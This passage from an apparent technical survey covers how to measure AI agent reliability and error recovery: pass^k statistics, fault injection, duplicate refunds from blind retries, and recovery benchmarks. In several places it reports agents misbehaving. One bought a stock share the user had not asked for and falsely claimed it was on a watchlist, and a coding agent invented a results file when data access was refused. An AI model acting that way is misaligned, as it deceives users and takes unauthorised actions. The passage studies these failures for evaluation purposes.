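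They chose the plug-in because the unbiased estimate is zero whenever a task has fewer than k successes, which makes it hard to tell weak models apart on difficult tasks. That is reasonable for ranking models, but the plug-in overestimates, on average, the probability that 20 runs all succeed. For a task with ρ = 0.90, the true pass^20 is 0.12, while the plug-in based on 20 runs averages 0.26.

Subtracting one plug-in score from another doesn't remove the bias, because the bias varies with ρ. If a protocol raised that task's success rate from 0.90 to 1.00, the true pass^20 would rise by 0.88, but the plug-in score would rise by only 0.74 on average. An evaluator should also check that all the scores come from the same formula. Claude Opus 5's published 47.53% matches 241 out of 507, so it appears to come from the unbiased estimator, while Astra's published 46.89% is above its 231 out of 507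 (45.56%). An evaluator can compare the two fairly using the number of tasks each completed in all 20 runs.

Faults outside the agent can also spoil a long series of runs. Li and colleagues count system and connection errors as failures. If such errors made a random 1% of runs fail, a perfect agent would succeed in all 20 runs on only 82% of tasks.

The simulated user adds another source of variation. In an audit of 9,157 conversations with follow-up messages from that user, automated judges flagged an unsupported or contradictory message in about 10%. Human reviewers confirmed only about half of the flagged messages they examined. An evaluator comparing a protocol with an unaided agent should therefore use the same simulated user for both, and should log system errors separately so that they aren't mistaken for an effect of the protocol.

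All of these scores depend on judging success by the final database. Across 12 of the models, 67% of 79,853 failed runs ended normally after changing a record, with no error in the last tool response. An evaluator who relied on those signs would have counted these failed runs as successes.

### What pass^k leaves out

A high pass^k means that an agent can succeed at a task repeatedly under the conditions of the test. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) points out that τ-bench uses the measure without changing those conditions or introducing faults. Rabanser and colleagues treat repeated success as one part of reliability and propose twelve metrics in four groups: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

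Consistency includes whether an agent reaches the same outcome, takes similar actions in a similar order, and uses similar amounts of time and money across runs. Their measure of outcome consistency is (2p − 1)², averaged over tasks, where p is the share of a task's runs that succeed. It equals 1 if the runs all succeed or all fail, and 0 if half succeed. Editing raises this measure from 0.45 to 0.71 in the constructed example, using the true success rates.

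Outcome consistency can't replace pass^k, because consistent failure scores as well as consistent success. The study's results page, Princeton's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, lists one agent with 32.1% accuracy and an outcome consistency of 0.69, and another with 73.8% accuracy and a consistency of 0.46. *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts τ-bench to Southeast Asian languages, measures consistency as pass^3 divided by pass@1. That ratio has a similar weakness, because an agent that always completes the same tenth of the tasks and always fails the rest gets a perfect 1.

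Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness by comparing accuracy before and after they inject tool failures, change data formats, or reword the user's instructions. Most of their 15 models handled the failures and format changes well, but the models differed considerably in how well they handled new wording. An agent could refund order 4821 correctly eight times in a row when the request is worded the same way each time, then fail when the customer asks for "my money back". To include this in pass^k, an evaluator can give each run a randomly chosen paraphrase, so that ρ becomes the probability of success averaged over the wordings.

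Pass@k can miss a loss of reliability that pass^k shows. In *Claw-Eval*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) made tools return errors at random. The share of tasks that models passed at least once in three attempts (pass@3) stayed fairly stable, but the share they passed all three times (pass^3) fell by up to 24 points.

Predictability is whether anyone can tell in advance which runs will fail. Rabanser and colleagues ask each agent how confident it is after a task, then check whether that confidence matches its success rate and is higher for successes than for failures. Two agents with the same pass^8 can differ greatly in predictability. If one reports low confidence mainly when it is wrong, an operator can send those cases to a human.

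The safety score in this scheme is 1 minus the product of two numbers: the probability that an agent breaks a rule and the average severity of the consequences, weighted 0.25, 0.5 or 1 for low, medium or high. On τ-bench, the most common violations were wrong charges and refunds. A language model judged the violations, so the scores depend on its accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide a rare disaster among many harmless runs.

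This could happen with a repair protocol in the constructed example. Suppose 20 of the agent's 200 wrong actions per 1,000 tasks pay the wrong customer, and the other 180 only delay a refund. If the monitor only checks whether the item has been returned, all 20 wrong payments could be among the 50 errors it misses. Average success would still rise to 0.916 and pass^8 to 0.554, but the number of wrong payments would stay at 20.

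Ye and colleagues set a run's score to zero if the agent takes a forbidden action. This stops a harmful run from passing, but a run that makes a wrong payment gets the same score as one that fails completely and harms nobody. A separate harm rate, such as wrong payments per 1,000 requests, distinguishes the two.

### Which measure to use

pass@1 is the right main measure when an agent handles many different requests once each and most failures cost about the same. Over 1,000 requests, the constructed editor reduces the expected number of failures from 200 to 84, however those failures are distributed among the tasks. For this reason, total gain uses average success.

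pass^k is more useful when one failure spoils a series of successes. If an agent prepares a firm's accounts every working day, pass^20 approximates its chance of getting through a month without a mistake. The evaluator should choose k from the intended use before seeing the results, since a different k can change which protocol looks best. Large values of k also make the estimate noisier. If the question is which kinds of request an agent may handle unattended, the success rates for each kind are more informative than one average pass^k.

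pass@k fits cases where failed attempts are harmless and something can reliably identify the successful one, as a good test suite can for a draft program. A refund desk usually has neither advantage. There, pass@k is mainly a diagnostic: it shows how often several fresh attempts would include a success, if a perfect selector could find it.

When some failures are much worse than others, the harm rate should be the first measure. The operator can set a maximum acceptable rate, reject any protocol that exceeds it, and compare the rest by pass@1 or pass^k. The limit should depend partly on who checks the agent's work. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent with 90% success and unpredictable failures may be a useful assistant when a person approves each action, but unacceptable when its actions take effect immediately.

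## Test repair on deliberately injected faults

Some failures happen too rarely to study by waiting for them. A payment service might lose a confirmation only once in several thousand refunds, so collecting a hundred examples could take hundreds of thousands of runs. With fault injection, the experimenter causes the failure on purpose, and therefore knows what went wrong, where it happened and what would count as a repair.

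The experimenter can put the fault in the environment or in the agent's history. Environment faults include timeouts, missing functions and lost confirmations, and they occur even when the agent has done everything right. A history fault is a wrong action that the experimenter writes into the record, such as a refund on order 4812 instead of 4821. History faults are closer to the accidental errors that resampling and editing should fix. Environment faults still matter, because an agent can respond to a timeout by making a mistake of its own.

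### The procedure

An evaluator should first define exactly what the fault does. *ReliabilityBench* describes each fault by its probability, its effect on the tool's response, and whether a retry can succeed. An evaluator should also record whether the tool runs. In *ReliabilityBench*, a simulated timeout returns an error without running the tool, so retrying is safe. But if a tool issues a refund and the confirmation is lost, the agent can receive the same error message, and retrying could issue a second refund.

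The evaluator also has to choose when the fault occurs. A fixed probability per tool call resembles an unreliable service, but it gives longer tasks more faults. At 17.5% per call, ReliabilityBench's medium setting, a task with two calls has a 32% chance of at least one fault and a task with five calls has a 62% chance. A protocol that makes extra calls to repair an error is also subject to more faults. To compare protocols on equal terms, the evaluator can attach the fault to a specific event, such as the first refund call, and start every protocol from the same checkpoint. If the fault is a wrong action that has already run, the database must contain its effects.

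Each protocol then needs a run with the fault and a run without it. Runs without the fault show how often the protocol spoils correct work. They are also needed because injection sets the error rate artificially, which can make the measured gain misleading. Suppose an experimenter replaced all 1,000 proposed actions in the constructed example with wrong ones. If the monitor and editor handled them like natural errors, they would repair 600, a gain of 60 points. In normal use only 20% of proposals are wrong, and the gain is 11.6 points.

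Finally, the evaluator scores whether the error is gone and whether the task is finished. For actions such as payments, a third check should count how many times each action took effect. Sah and colleagues do this in UndoBench by checking the final state and separately logging every external effect, which exposes duplicates and omissions.

### Condition recovery on success without the fault

An agent that fails a task after a fault might have failed it without the fault. Suppose one agent completes 80% of tasks when no fault is injected and recovers from half of the faults on those tasks, while another completes 40% but always recovers. Both would succeed in 40% of runs with faults.

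UndoBench separates these cases by pairing each faulted run with a run of the same task, under the same random seed, without the fault. If Cᵢ is 1 when the normal run of pair i succeeds and Fᵢ is 1 when the faulted run succeeds, the conditional recovery rate is

Σ CᵢFᵢ / Σ Cᵢ

The main experiment used two small Llama models on 12 workflows in areas such as payments, databases and messaging. In every faulted run, a tool call took effect but its confirmation never arrived. The agents succeeded in 83.54% of 2,880 normal runs and 39.03% of the matching faulted runs. Among the 2,406 pairs in which the normal run succeeded, the agents recovered from the fault in 46.72%.

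The conditional rate should appear alongside the unconditional one. One storage workflow has no conditional rate because the agents never completed it, even without a fault. Conditioning can also leave protocols with different sets of tasks. Sah and colleagues therefore repeated their comparison of two kinds of fault on the 743 cases where the normal run had succeeded in both experiments.

Random variation between runs distorts this rate, just as it inflates counts of fixes and new errors. If the experimenter injected a fault with no effect into independent runs of the constructed example, the conditional recovery rate would be (0.95² + 0.65²) / (0.95 + 0.65), or 0.83, so the agent would appear not to recover from 17% of harmless faults. Using the same seed helps, but the model's output can still diverge once the fault changes its input. Running each task a second time without a fault would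 measure this variation and give a fairer benchmark than 100%.

An agent's apparent ability to recover may also come from its tools. Retrying alone gave a conditional recovery rate of 42.77%, compared with 53.49% when an idempotency key, a label that lets a server recognise a repeated request, was added. Only three of the 12 workflows had servers that used these keys, and agents always recovered in those three. The overall difference was uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0 to 24 percentage points, because running 20 seeds per workflow still leaves only 12 independent cases.

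In a later experiment with Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, Sah and colleagues made all the servers recognise the keys, and recovery rose from 33.20% to 97.24%. An evaluator testing an editing protocol on the original servers might have blamed the editor for failures that changing the servers would prevent.

### Why a blind retry can duplicate an action

When the confirmation of a refund is lost, the agent sees only a timeout. If it resends the request and the service does not recognise the duplicate, the customer receives the money twice. The first action was correct, and the retry introduced the error.

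Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, tested a wrapper that checks whether an action has taken effect before allowing a retry. They used two tasks. In one, the agent creates and activates a customer account and sends exactly one welcome message. In the other, it updates an invoice row and creates a matching record. A simulator injected four kinds of fault at three levels:

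| Fault | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout after the request was sent | 5% | 20% | 35% |
| Change not yet visible when checked | 5% | 15% | 25% |
| Only part of the action completed | 3% | 10% | 15% |
| Conflict with another change | 2% | 5% | 10% |

The main experiment compared the wrapper with an agent that retried without checking. Both used Gemini Flash-Lite at temperature zero, allowed one retry per operation and had the same sequence of fault seeds. Each combination of task, fault level and method had 25 runs.

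| Task and fault level | Success, retry only | Success, verify before retry | Runs with duplicates, retry only | Runs with duplicates, verify before retry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer, low | 92% | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| Customer, medium | 84% | 100% | 44% | 16% |
| Customer, high | 64% | 100% | 72% | 20% |
| Invoice, low | 100% | 100% | 32% | 0% |
| Invoice, medium | 96% | 96% | 52% | 16% |
| Invoice, high | 96% | 100% | 76% | 20% |

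Duplicates fell in every setting, but the p-values for the customer task were 0.050 at the low level and 0.062 at the medium level, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The paper nevertheless calls the reduction significant in all settings. Success rose significantly only for the customer task at the high level.

A run can evidently contain a duplicate and still count as a success. At the high level on the invoice task, 96% of the retry-only runs succeeded and 76% contained a duplicate, so at least 72% succeeded with a duplicate. Task success alone would have shown almost no difference between the methods.

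The wrapper also combines two remedies, checking the state and attaching idempotency keys, whereas the retry-only agent is instructed to omit the keys. The main comparison therefore cannot show how much of the improvement comes from checking.

A smaller experiment, on the customer task at the medium level, added a verification-only arm, which checked whether each action had succeeded but never retried. If it could not confirm success, it reported a failure. This arm completed about 80% of tasks and produced duplicates in 20%. Verify before retry completed about 72%, with duplicates in 28%, and retry only completed about 58%, with duplicates in 42%. The settings differed from the main experiment, so the absolute rates cannot be compared with those in the table. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues describe the two methods that check as comparable and conclude that checking matters more than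 retrying.

That conclusion depends on the mix of faults. Consider 100 refund calls that time out, of which 70 had already gone through and 30 had not. These figures are constructed, and they assume that every retry works and that the server does not recognise repeats:

| | Paid once | Paid twice | Not paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry only | 30 | 70 | 0 |
| Verification only | 70 | 0 | 30 |
| Verify before retry, perfect check | 100 | 0 | 0 |
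| Verify before retry, check misses 10% of completed refunds | 93 | 7 | 0 |

If only 10 of the 100 refunds had gone through, retrying blindly would leave 90 customers correctly paid, and verification alone would leave 10. The simulator's timeouts all occur after the request is sent, which makes retrying look worse than it would if many requests never reached the server. The simulator's delayed updates can also cause the check to return the wrong result, which may explain why some duplicates remained.

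UndoBench shows that recovery depends heavily on when a fault occurs. With the two newer models, plain retrying recovered from 78.44% of failures that happened before the tool changed anything, but only 21.48% of lost confirmations. Sah and colleagues also interrupted four workflows partway through a series of changes. Plain retrying never recovered from these interruptions, and verify before retry recovered in 25.89% of cases. All of those recoveries came from a cloud deployment where the agent could see which part was finished and had a tool to complete the rest. In a database workflow, the check could not identify the partial change correctly. A single recovery score averaged over these faults would depend mostly on how many of each the experimenter included.

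### When the agent needs another route

Retrying is useless if a function is permanently unavailable. In *Hell or High Water*, Wang, Hager and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents then look for an alternative. They converted a set of database questions into 830 test problems and 4,450 functions. Each problem had at least two solutions with no functions in common. When the agent tried one solution, the software could disable that solution and leave another available, so the problem could always be solved.

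The models had to search for suitable functions, and their accuracy fell sharply when the software disabled their first choice:

| Model | No injected fault | First solution disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 71.4% | 41.1% |
| GPT-4o | 60.5% | 38.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 38.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 42.3% | 23.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 64.1% | 35.3% |

Gemini had the highest accuracy with the fault, but GPT-4o kept a larger share of its normal accuracy, 63% against 58%. Both differences are small relative to the sampling error, but they show that adjusting for normal accuracy can change a ranking. The models are also old, so these figures are weak evidence about current agents.

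The agent received an error message stating that the function was unavailable and that it should try another. It often failed to recover because it couldn't find the right function, which never appeared in its search results in 53% to 66% of failures, depending on the model. When Wang and colleagues gave Qwen only the three functions it needed, disabling one caused only a slight drop in performance. An evaluator testing a repair protocol here should record separately whether the agent recognised the failure and whether it found the alternative. An editor that names the right function does part of the agent's search for it, whereas one that only says to "try another function" repeats the error message.

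They also created problems that no available function could solve. Llama 3.3 often stopped before its budget ran out, but Qwen usually kept going. Tests of repair should include such cases, because an agent that never stops may do harm while looking for a solution that does not exist.

### Write wrong actions into the history

*ParaRecover* (Guan, Yin and Shen, 2026) tests whether models can find and correct mistakes in a plan that is already under way. The plan divides a task into subtasks and records which ones depend on others. A model reads the previous plan and the latest tool results, explains what went wrong, and writes a new plan. Another language model simulates the tools.

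The benchmark has 10,626 cases. In 7,814 of them, the researchers inserted errors into trajectories, and the other 2,812 contain errors from real runs. The 14 error types include wrong dependencies, invalid arguments, missing or unnecessary tool calls, and timeouts. Level 1 contains errors from the latest round, while in Level 2 earlier errors have spread or new ones have joined them. (*CRITICTOOL* (2025) is a related benchmark, which Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, describe as a test of whether models can critique their own tool-calling errors.)

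Guan and colleagues scored the structure of each new plan, the diagnosis, and the quality of the revision. Separately, they ran the plan and recorded whether the task finished within 40 rounds. Across the models and both levels, between 88.8% and 94.8% of tasks finished, but the revision scores were much lower. Claude Opus 4.6 finished 94.8% of Level 1 tasks but scored 55.2 out of 100 for revision, and GPT-4o-mini finished 89.3% and scored 29.8.

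The generous limit explains part of this gap. In one case, an agent blamed the wrong subtask for an empty response and restarted the whole workflow, so it needed 18 rounds instead of 6. It still finished, but a customer-service agent that restarted its workflow might have repeated several account changes. The high completion rates are also hard to interpret because the study does not report how often the same tasks finish when no errors are injected.

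Unnecessary tool calls were the hardest errors to diagnose, probably because they produce no error message. At Level 1, GPT-4o-mini's diagnosis score was 31.9 for unnecessary calls and 57.9 for missing arguments, while DeepSeek-V4-flash scored 69.3 and 81.8. A language model judge assigned most of these scores, and its marks matched those of human annotators in about 81% of checks. Counts of rounds and completed tasks don't depend on the judge, so they are a useful cross-check.

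An inserted mistake may also be easier to correct than the agent's own. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), an experiment cited by Woo and colleagues, presented the same false statement either as the model's own thought or as something else. In mathematics and logic tasks, models flagged the statement 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it was not presented as their own thought. An experimenter who writes a wrong refund into the history should therefore put it where the agent's own calls normally appear. The wording may still not resemble the agent's own, a problem SecondChance avoids by starting from errors agents actually made.

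### Combine faults with repeated runs

A protocol that recovers from a fault once may not do so reliably. Suppose a fault occurs in a run with probability φ, and the agent succeeds with probability ρ₀ without it and ρ₁ with it. If faults are independent between runs, then

ρ = (1 − φ)ρ₀ + φρ₁

and pass^k is ρᵏ, as before. Take an easy task from the constructed example, where ρ₀ is 0.95, and add a fault in 10% of runs that lowers success to 0.50. Average success falls only from 0.95 to 0.905, but pass^8 falls from 0.66 to 0.45. A protocol that raised ρ₁ to 0.80 would bring pass^8 back up to 0.58. If a long outage affected several runs together, the runs would no longer be independent and this formula would not apply.

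ReliabilityBench combines tool faults with reworded requests and repeated runs on 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. Gemini 2.0 Flash's success rate was 96.9% under normal conditions and 84.0% with both reworded requests and tool faults. The paper labels the 96.9% figure pass@1 in one place and pass^2 in another, so it is unclear how much of the drop concerns repeated success. Each configuration ran only twice, too few times to show much about consistency over many runs.

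The benchmark also compares ReAct, in which the agent alternates between reasoning and acting, with Reflexion, which adds a step where the agent reflects on its failures. ReAct recovered from 38 of 47 faults and Reflexion from 35 of 52. Reflexion also made more extra tool calls per fault (1.8 versus 1.2). These results give no reason to assume that more reflection means better repair, but 99 faults are too few to establish that ReAct is better.

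In a separate test that injected one type of fault at a time, 79 of 80 runs succeeded with timeouts (98.75%) and 75 of 80 with rate limits (93.75%), a difference of four runs. Retrying after these timeouts was safe because the tool had not run. An agent that handles them well could still pay a refund twice if the tool ran but its confirmation was lost.

### Faults that announce themselves

The strongest reasons to use injected faults are that the experimenter knows the right answer and can repeat the test exactly. Woo and colleagues, for instance, used software that always returns the same output for the same input, so they could change how an agent learned about an error and attribute any difference in its next action to that change.

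The drawback of injecting faults is that many of them come with an error message, while many of an agent's own mistakes do not. *OrchestraBench* (2026) shows how much this can matter for recovery. It injected five kinds of failure into a chain of arithmetic steps carried out by Claude Sonnet 4.6, with 30 runs for each kind. The agent always recovered from a failed tool by doing the calculation itself. It never recovered from misleading context, conflicting results from other agents, or an action taken too early. Retrying reproduced these errors because their cause remained.

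The result for failed tools was also fragile, with recovery falling from 100% to 70% when the same problem appeared in a business setting. An evaluator should therefore report results separately for announced and silent faults. If error messages let the monitor in the constructed example catch every injected error, the editor would repair 80% of them, compared with 60% of natural errors.

Even when an error message announces a fault, whether the agent repairs it depends on how the message reaches the agent. Woo and colleagues tested 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on temporary errors, errors that a corrected argument would fix, and errors that the agent could not fix. When a temporary error appeared in the tool's response, as it normally does, five of the six models in the first experiment repeated the call in at most 37% of cases. When the researchers removed the failed call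 and described it in a note in the user's message, the same five models almost always repeated the call.

That arrangement made the agent less likely to stop when it should have. Llama 3.3 70B correctly stopped after 95% of unfixable errors when the message stayed in the tool's response. It stopped after only 2% when the failed call was removed and the note was added to the original request, although the note included an instruction to report the problem. Keeping the failed call and placing the same note in a new user message raised the figure to 100%.

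If one repair protocol deletes the failed attempt and another keeps it and adds a critique, a difference in their results could come from the critique, from the deleted history, or from where the new text appears. To isolate the effect of the critique, the evaluator should keep the history and the position of the new text the same and change only its content.

Woo and colleagues then built the last arrangement into the software that runs the models. On the ToolMaze benchmark, this raised success on announced errors by 14.2 points for smaller models and 10.5 for larger ones. It had no measurable effect on another set of 24 multi-turn tasks, scored on their final state. The software detected and correctly diagnosed only 29.8% of ToolMaze's announced errors, and a version given the exact type of every fault did better.

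Woo and colleagues also tested the notes on a coding agent that needed data from a service. When the service refused access, the agent reported the problem in all 12 runs with the note and in 7 of 12 without it. In 5 of the runs without the note, it wrote a file of results that it must have invented. The sample is small, but it shows why a test should give credit for stopping when no repair is possible. For temporary errors, the notes say that repeating the call should work, which is risky if the call has side effects. Woo and colleagues tested this advice in settings such as read-only tools and did not measure side effects. They recommend limiting it to calls that are safe to repeat, which would exclude a refund unless the payment service can recognise duplicates.

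## Test repair on mistakes that agents make themselves

When a customer-service agent switches on roaming for the wrong phone line, the tool reports success. Nothing in the agent's history marks the mistake, so a protocol that handles timeouts well may never react to it. To test repair on such errors, an evaluator can collect them from ordinary runs and have every agent or protocol resume from the same point. The SecondChance benchmark (Dokme et al.) does this with errors from τ²-bench's customer-service tasks, BFCL's multi-turn tool-use tasks, and AppWorld's personal apps.

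### From ordinary runs to checkpoints

The procedure starts with runs without inserted faults. For SecondChance, ten open-weight models attempted 487 tasks and produced 4,568 usable runs. A program replayed every run and flagged changes to the stored data that differed from the task's reference solution, such as a wrong value or an unwanted record. It flagged 1,886 changes in 1,185 runs. The program checked the 1,517 successful runs as well as the failed ones, because an agent can pass a task's test despite changing something it shouldn't have.

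A flagged change may be acceptable. For example, the reference solution might refund a customer's bank card when the agent and the customer had agreed on a gift card. The evaluator has to check each flagged change against the request, the policy and the information the agent had at the time. In SecondChance, a language model picked out doubtful cases for individual review. Of the 129 errors in the final set, 27 were reviewed this way. The other 102 had only the automatic checks, so a few may be acceptable actions that differ from the reference.

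Dokme and colleagues grouped the candidate errors by environment, kind of error and model size, then drew from each group in turn, with at most two errors per task. They chose the errors without looking at how any model later recovered. An evaluator who chooses errors after seeing the results can make almost any protocol look good.

The checkpoint for each error holds the state of the environment right after the mistake and the history visible to the agent. Before a model takes over, the software restores and verifies a fresh copy. In tasks with a customer, a simulated user responds to what the new agent says instead of repeating the recorded replies. A checkpoint is also used only if the screen finds no other unresolved error in the data, so that every agent inherits one known mistake. The history could still contain a mistake that left no trace in the data, such as wrong advice to the customer.

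The evaluator then establishes whether each error is fixable, and only after that do the agents resume.

### Score the repair and the task separately

Suppose an agent has refunded order 4812 instead of order 4821. Applied to this case, the main scores in SecondChance are:

- Correction: order 4812 is back in its earlier state.
- Protected state: the agent has not damaged any other order.
- Task success: order 4821 has its refund.
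- Disclosure: the agent has told the customer about the mistake.
- Durability: the correction is still in place when the run ends.

For a recovery to be complete, the agent must correct the mistake, leave protected state intact and succeed at the task. In tasks with a customer, it must also disclose the error, follow the policy, make no false claims and give the customer what they asked for. A language model judges the requirements that depend on the conversation. Two of the researchers independently agreed with it on all 60 answers they checked, but these came from only ten conversations.

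Without a separate correction score, AppWorld runs can count as recoveries even when the original error remains. This happened in 40 of the 84 resumed runs that passed the task's test. Judged by task success alone, a repair plan appeared to double the number of recoveries, from 16 to 32. The number of complete recoveries rose from 7 to 18.

The rule for disclosing errors can also change how protocols compare. In a repeat of the τ²-bench test, GPT-6.1-sol had 54 runs under each condition, all on errors with a known fix. It recovered completely in 32 runs when told where the error was and in 44 when given a repair plan. Under a stricter rule, which requires the agent to explain the error and get the customer's agreement before correcting it, the counts were 2 and 43. The plan told the agent to ask first, whereas an agent that knew only the location usually fixed the error and reported it afterwards.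 Evaluators should set such rules before the test and give agents the same instructions about them under every protocol.

### Four levels of help

Twelve models resumed from the checkpoints under four conditions: no help, a one-sentence notice that an earlier action was a mistake, the same notice with the action named, and a repair plan. The plan included a description of what the action had changed, a verified way to undo it if one existed, and guidance on when to involve the customer. The ten open-weight models ran in all three environments, while GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-6.1-sol ran in all but AppWorld. There was one run per checkpoint, model and condition, for a total of 5,760 runs.

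The table gives the number of runs that corrected the error, followed by the number of complete recoveries:

| Environment (runs per condition) | No help | Notice | Location | Repair plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench (455) | 9 / 8 | 11 / 9 | 14 / 11 | 54 / 17 |
| BFCL (444) | 11 / 7 | 11 / 7 | 11 / 5 | 72 / 37 |
| AppWorld (538) | 8 / 7 | 11 / 11 | 8 / 8 | 25 / 18 |

The best model, GPT-6.1-sol, completed 16% of recoveries without help, 15% with a notice, 16% with the location and 27% with a plan. These figures cover only τ²-bench and BFCL, not AppWorld. That difference in coverage doesn't explain its lead, because the next best model, Gemma-4-31B, completed 14% with a plan on the same two environments.

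For most models, a notice or a location changed almost nothing. Without a plan, eleven of the twelve corrected no τ²-bench errors. The exception was GPT-6.1-sol, whose correction rate there rose with each level of help, from 24% to 29%, 37% and 42%. A monitor that only tells an agent "this action was wrong" gives it about as much information as the location condition did, so these results are discouraging for such protocols once an action has run. The plans also contained routes that the researchers had already verified, whereas a critic in deployment would have to work them out itself.

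Agents sometimes told the customer about an error without fixing it. With a plan, gpt-oss-20b acknowledged the error in 61% of its runs on the τ²-bench errors with a known fix, but it corrected none of the errors.

Many agents corrected the error but didn't finish the task. To find out how much of this was ordinary task difficulty, Dokme and colleagues ran ten open-weight models on 18 BFCL checkpoints with two further conditions. In one, the plan listed the exact calls that would fix the error. In the other, the software made those calls itself before the agent resumed. Each condition had 180 runs:

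| Condition | Error corrected at the end | Complete recovery |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 4 | 3 |
| Repair plan | 48 | 27 |
| Plan with exact calls | 74 | 33 |
| Software corrects the error first | 163 | 83 |

Even with the error already corrected, the agents completed fewer than half of the 180 tasks, so a realistic ceiling for a repair protocol here is closer to 83 than to 180. The plan reached about a third of that ceiling. The same models completed 64 of 180 tasks from a clean start. Any test of repair after an error would benefit from a control in which the error is already corrected, since a low recovery rate may just mean that the remaining work is hard.

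In 20 of the 180 runs that began with a corrected error, the agent undid the correction at least once. In the main study, the error was corrected in 168 of the runs with a plan, and the agent later undid the correction in 18 of them.

Unsuccessful runs can make recovery expensive. The next table covers the 37 τ²-bench and BFCL errors with a known fix, when the agent had a repair plan. The last column divides the model calls in all runs, including failures, by the number of complete recoveries:

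| Model | Corrected | Complete recovery | Median calls per run | Calls per complete recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-sol | 81% | 54% | 12 | 21 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 35% | 27% | 7 | 27 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 27% | 19% | 12 | 69 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 38% | 11% | 7 | 72 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11% | 3% | 10 | 391 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 38% | 3% | 9 | 415 |

GPT-5.4-mini has shorter runs than GPT-6.1-sol but needs more than three times as many calls per recovery. The figures for the last two models are rough because each completed only one recovery, and a second would have roughly halved its calls per recovery.

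### How fixability changes the denominator

Of the 129 errors, 57 have a demonstrated fix and 15 are proven unfixable from the environment's own code. The other 57 are "unknown", which means only that the search found neither a fix nor a proof.

With a repair plan, GPT-6.1-sol recovered from 20 of the 75 errors it faced, or 27%. The rate rises to 33% if the 15 errors proven unfixable are excluded, and to 54% if only the 37 with a demonstrated fix are counted. The last figure comes closest to measuring the agent's own ability, but those 37 are mostly simple errors that affect a single field. Reporting only the 54% would therefore overstate how often the agent recovers from a typical error in this set.

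The labels helped predict which errors runs corrected. No run corrected an error whose repair had been proven impossible, and runs corrected only four of the errors labelled unknown. However, 12 of the 57 errors with a demonstrated fix went uncorrected by every model under every condition.

Whether a mistake can be proved unfixable depends on how strictly the evaluator defines a correction. In one BFCL task, a user asked to add a company's stock to a watchlist. The agent had no tool for that, so it bought a share and told the user that the stock was on the list. The trading system can cancel an order but can't delete it from the records, and the reference solution requires the records to be unchanged. The error therefore counts as unfixable, although a cancelled order might satisfy a real customer.

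Knowing how to fix an error also doesn't show that the whole task can still be completed. Of the 18 τ²-bench errors with a demonstrated fix, the researchers had found a way to complete the task after only four. GPT-6.1-sol then completed the task after 13 of the 18, so at least nine of the other 14 tasks could also be completed.

### Errors that stay hidden in desktop work

In long desktop tasks, an error may stay hidden until the end. *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected 619 failed runs by six agents that operate a computer through its screen and, in some cases, a command line. In one run, a document listed ten award categories, but the agent counted nine and ordered nine trophies. The typical error became evident 17 steps after it occurred.

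The researchers made the tasks long enough by chaining shorter ones together, so that the result of one became an input to the next. They ran each chain in advance and recorded the correct value at every stage. When a run failed, they compared it with this record to help find the root cause, which was the earliest uncorrected action before which the task could still be solved. Experts then repaired any unrelated earlier mistakes, leaving one error in the history.

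Each failure supplied up to six checkpoints, at 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 steps after the root cause, for a total of 2,250. Each agent resumed from its own failures without being told that anything was wrong. It could take up to 100 more steps and had three attempts. The ranges below cover the six starting points:

| Agent | Recognised the error | Completed the task in at least one of three attempts |
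|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 16.2–32.3% | 18.9–25.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18.8–44.0% | 0–7.7% |
| Kimi-K3 | 7.8–18.5% | 7.4–23.1% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 21.8–32.7% | 2.3–6.4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 14.3–25.8% | 0–1.2% |
| OpenCUA-72B | 14.1–26.1% | 0–0.9% |

Runs in which the agent recognised the error succeeded only slightly more often than the others (15.6% compared with 12.2%, averaged over the six agents). The recognition score is based only on what an agent puts into words, so an agent that silently repaired its mistake would count as unaware of it.

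These low rates don't contradict the 52% self-recovery rate in ReInBench, because CUA-Recovery contains only failed runs and errors that the agent had not corrected, which excludes the easily corrected ones. The benchmark also requires the task to be solvable before the error, but not after it. Hu and colleagues describe the order for nine trophies as irreversible, yet such cases still count in the denominator.

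They also report that success tended to fall between 20 and 25 steps after the error, and suggest that the agents struggled because they could see only the last 20 screenshots. GPT 5.5's rate fell from 25.5% to 18.9%. But only 69 of the 2,250 checkpoints are from GPT 5.5, or about 12 per starting point, so a single checkpoint could account for a change of that size. The set of errors also changes with the starting point, because some runs ended, or their errors became evident, before the later starting points.

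*Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on shorter desktop tasks. Its benchmark, GUI-RobustEval, has 1,216 cases of 11 error types, and agents take over at depths of 0, 1, 3 or 5 steps. Qwen3-VL-Plus completed 55.1% of tasks at depth 0 and 33.5% at depth 5. All the other agents also did worse at depth 5 than at depth 0.

The meaning of depth 0 is unclear, because one passage of the paper places it immediately after the error and another describes it as a history with no error. The drop from depth 0 to depth 1 includes the full effect of making the mistake if the history contains no error, but only the effect of one further step if the error is already there. An evaluator should include both starting points and label them separately.

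Recovery scores also depend on skills that have little to do with repair. GPT 5.1 recognised 33.9% of errors when working alone and 34.6% when a second model, Jedi-7B, turned its plans into clicks. But its success rate at depth 0 was 23.4% alone and 55.8% with Jedi-7B. The success rates alone could give the false impression that the pair was much better at noticing mistakes.

### Whose history the agent inherits

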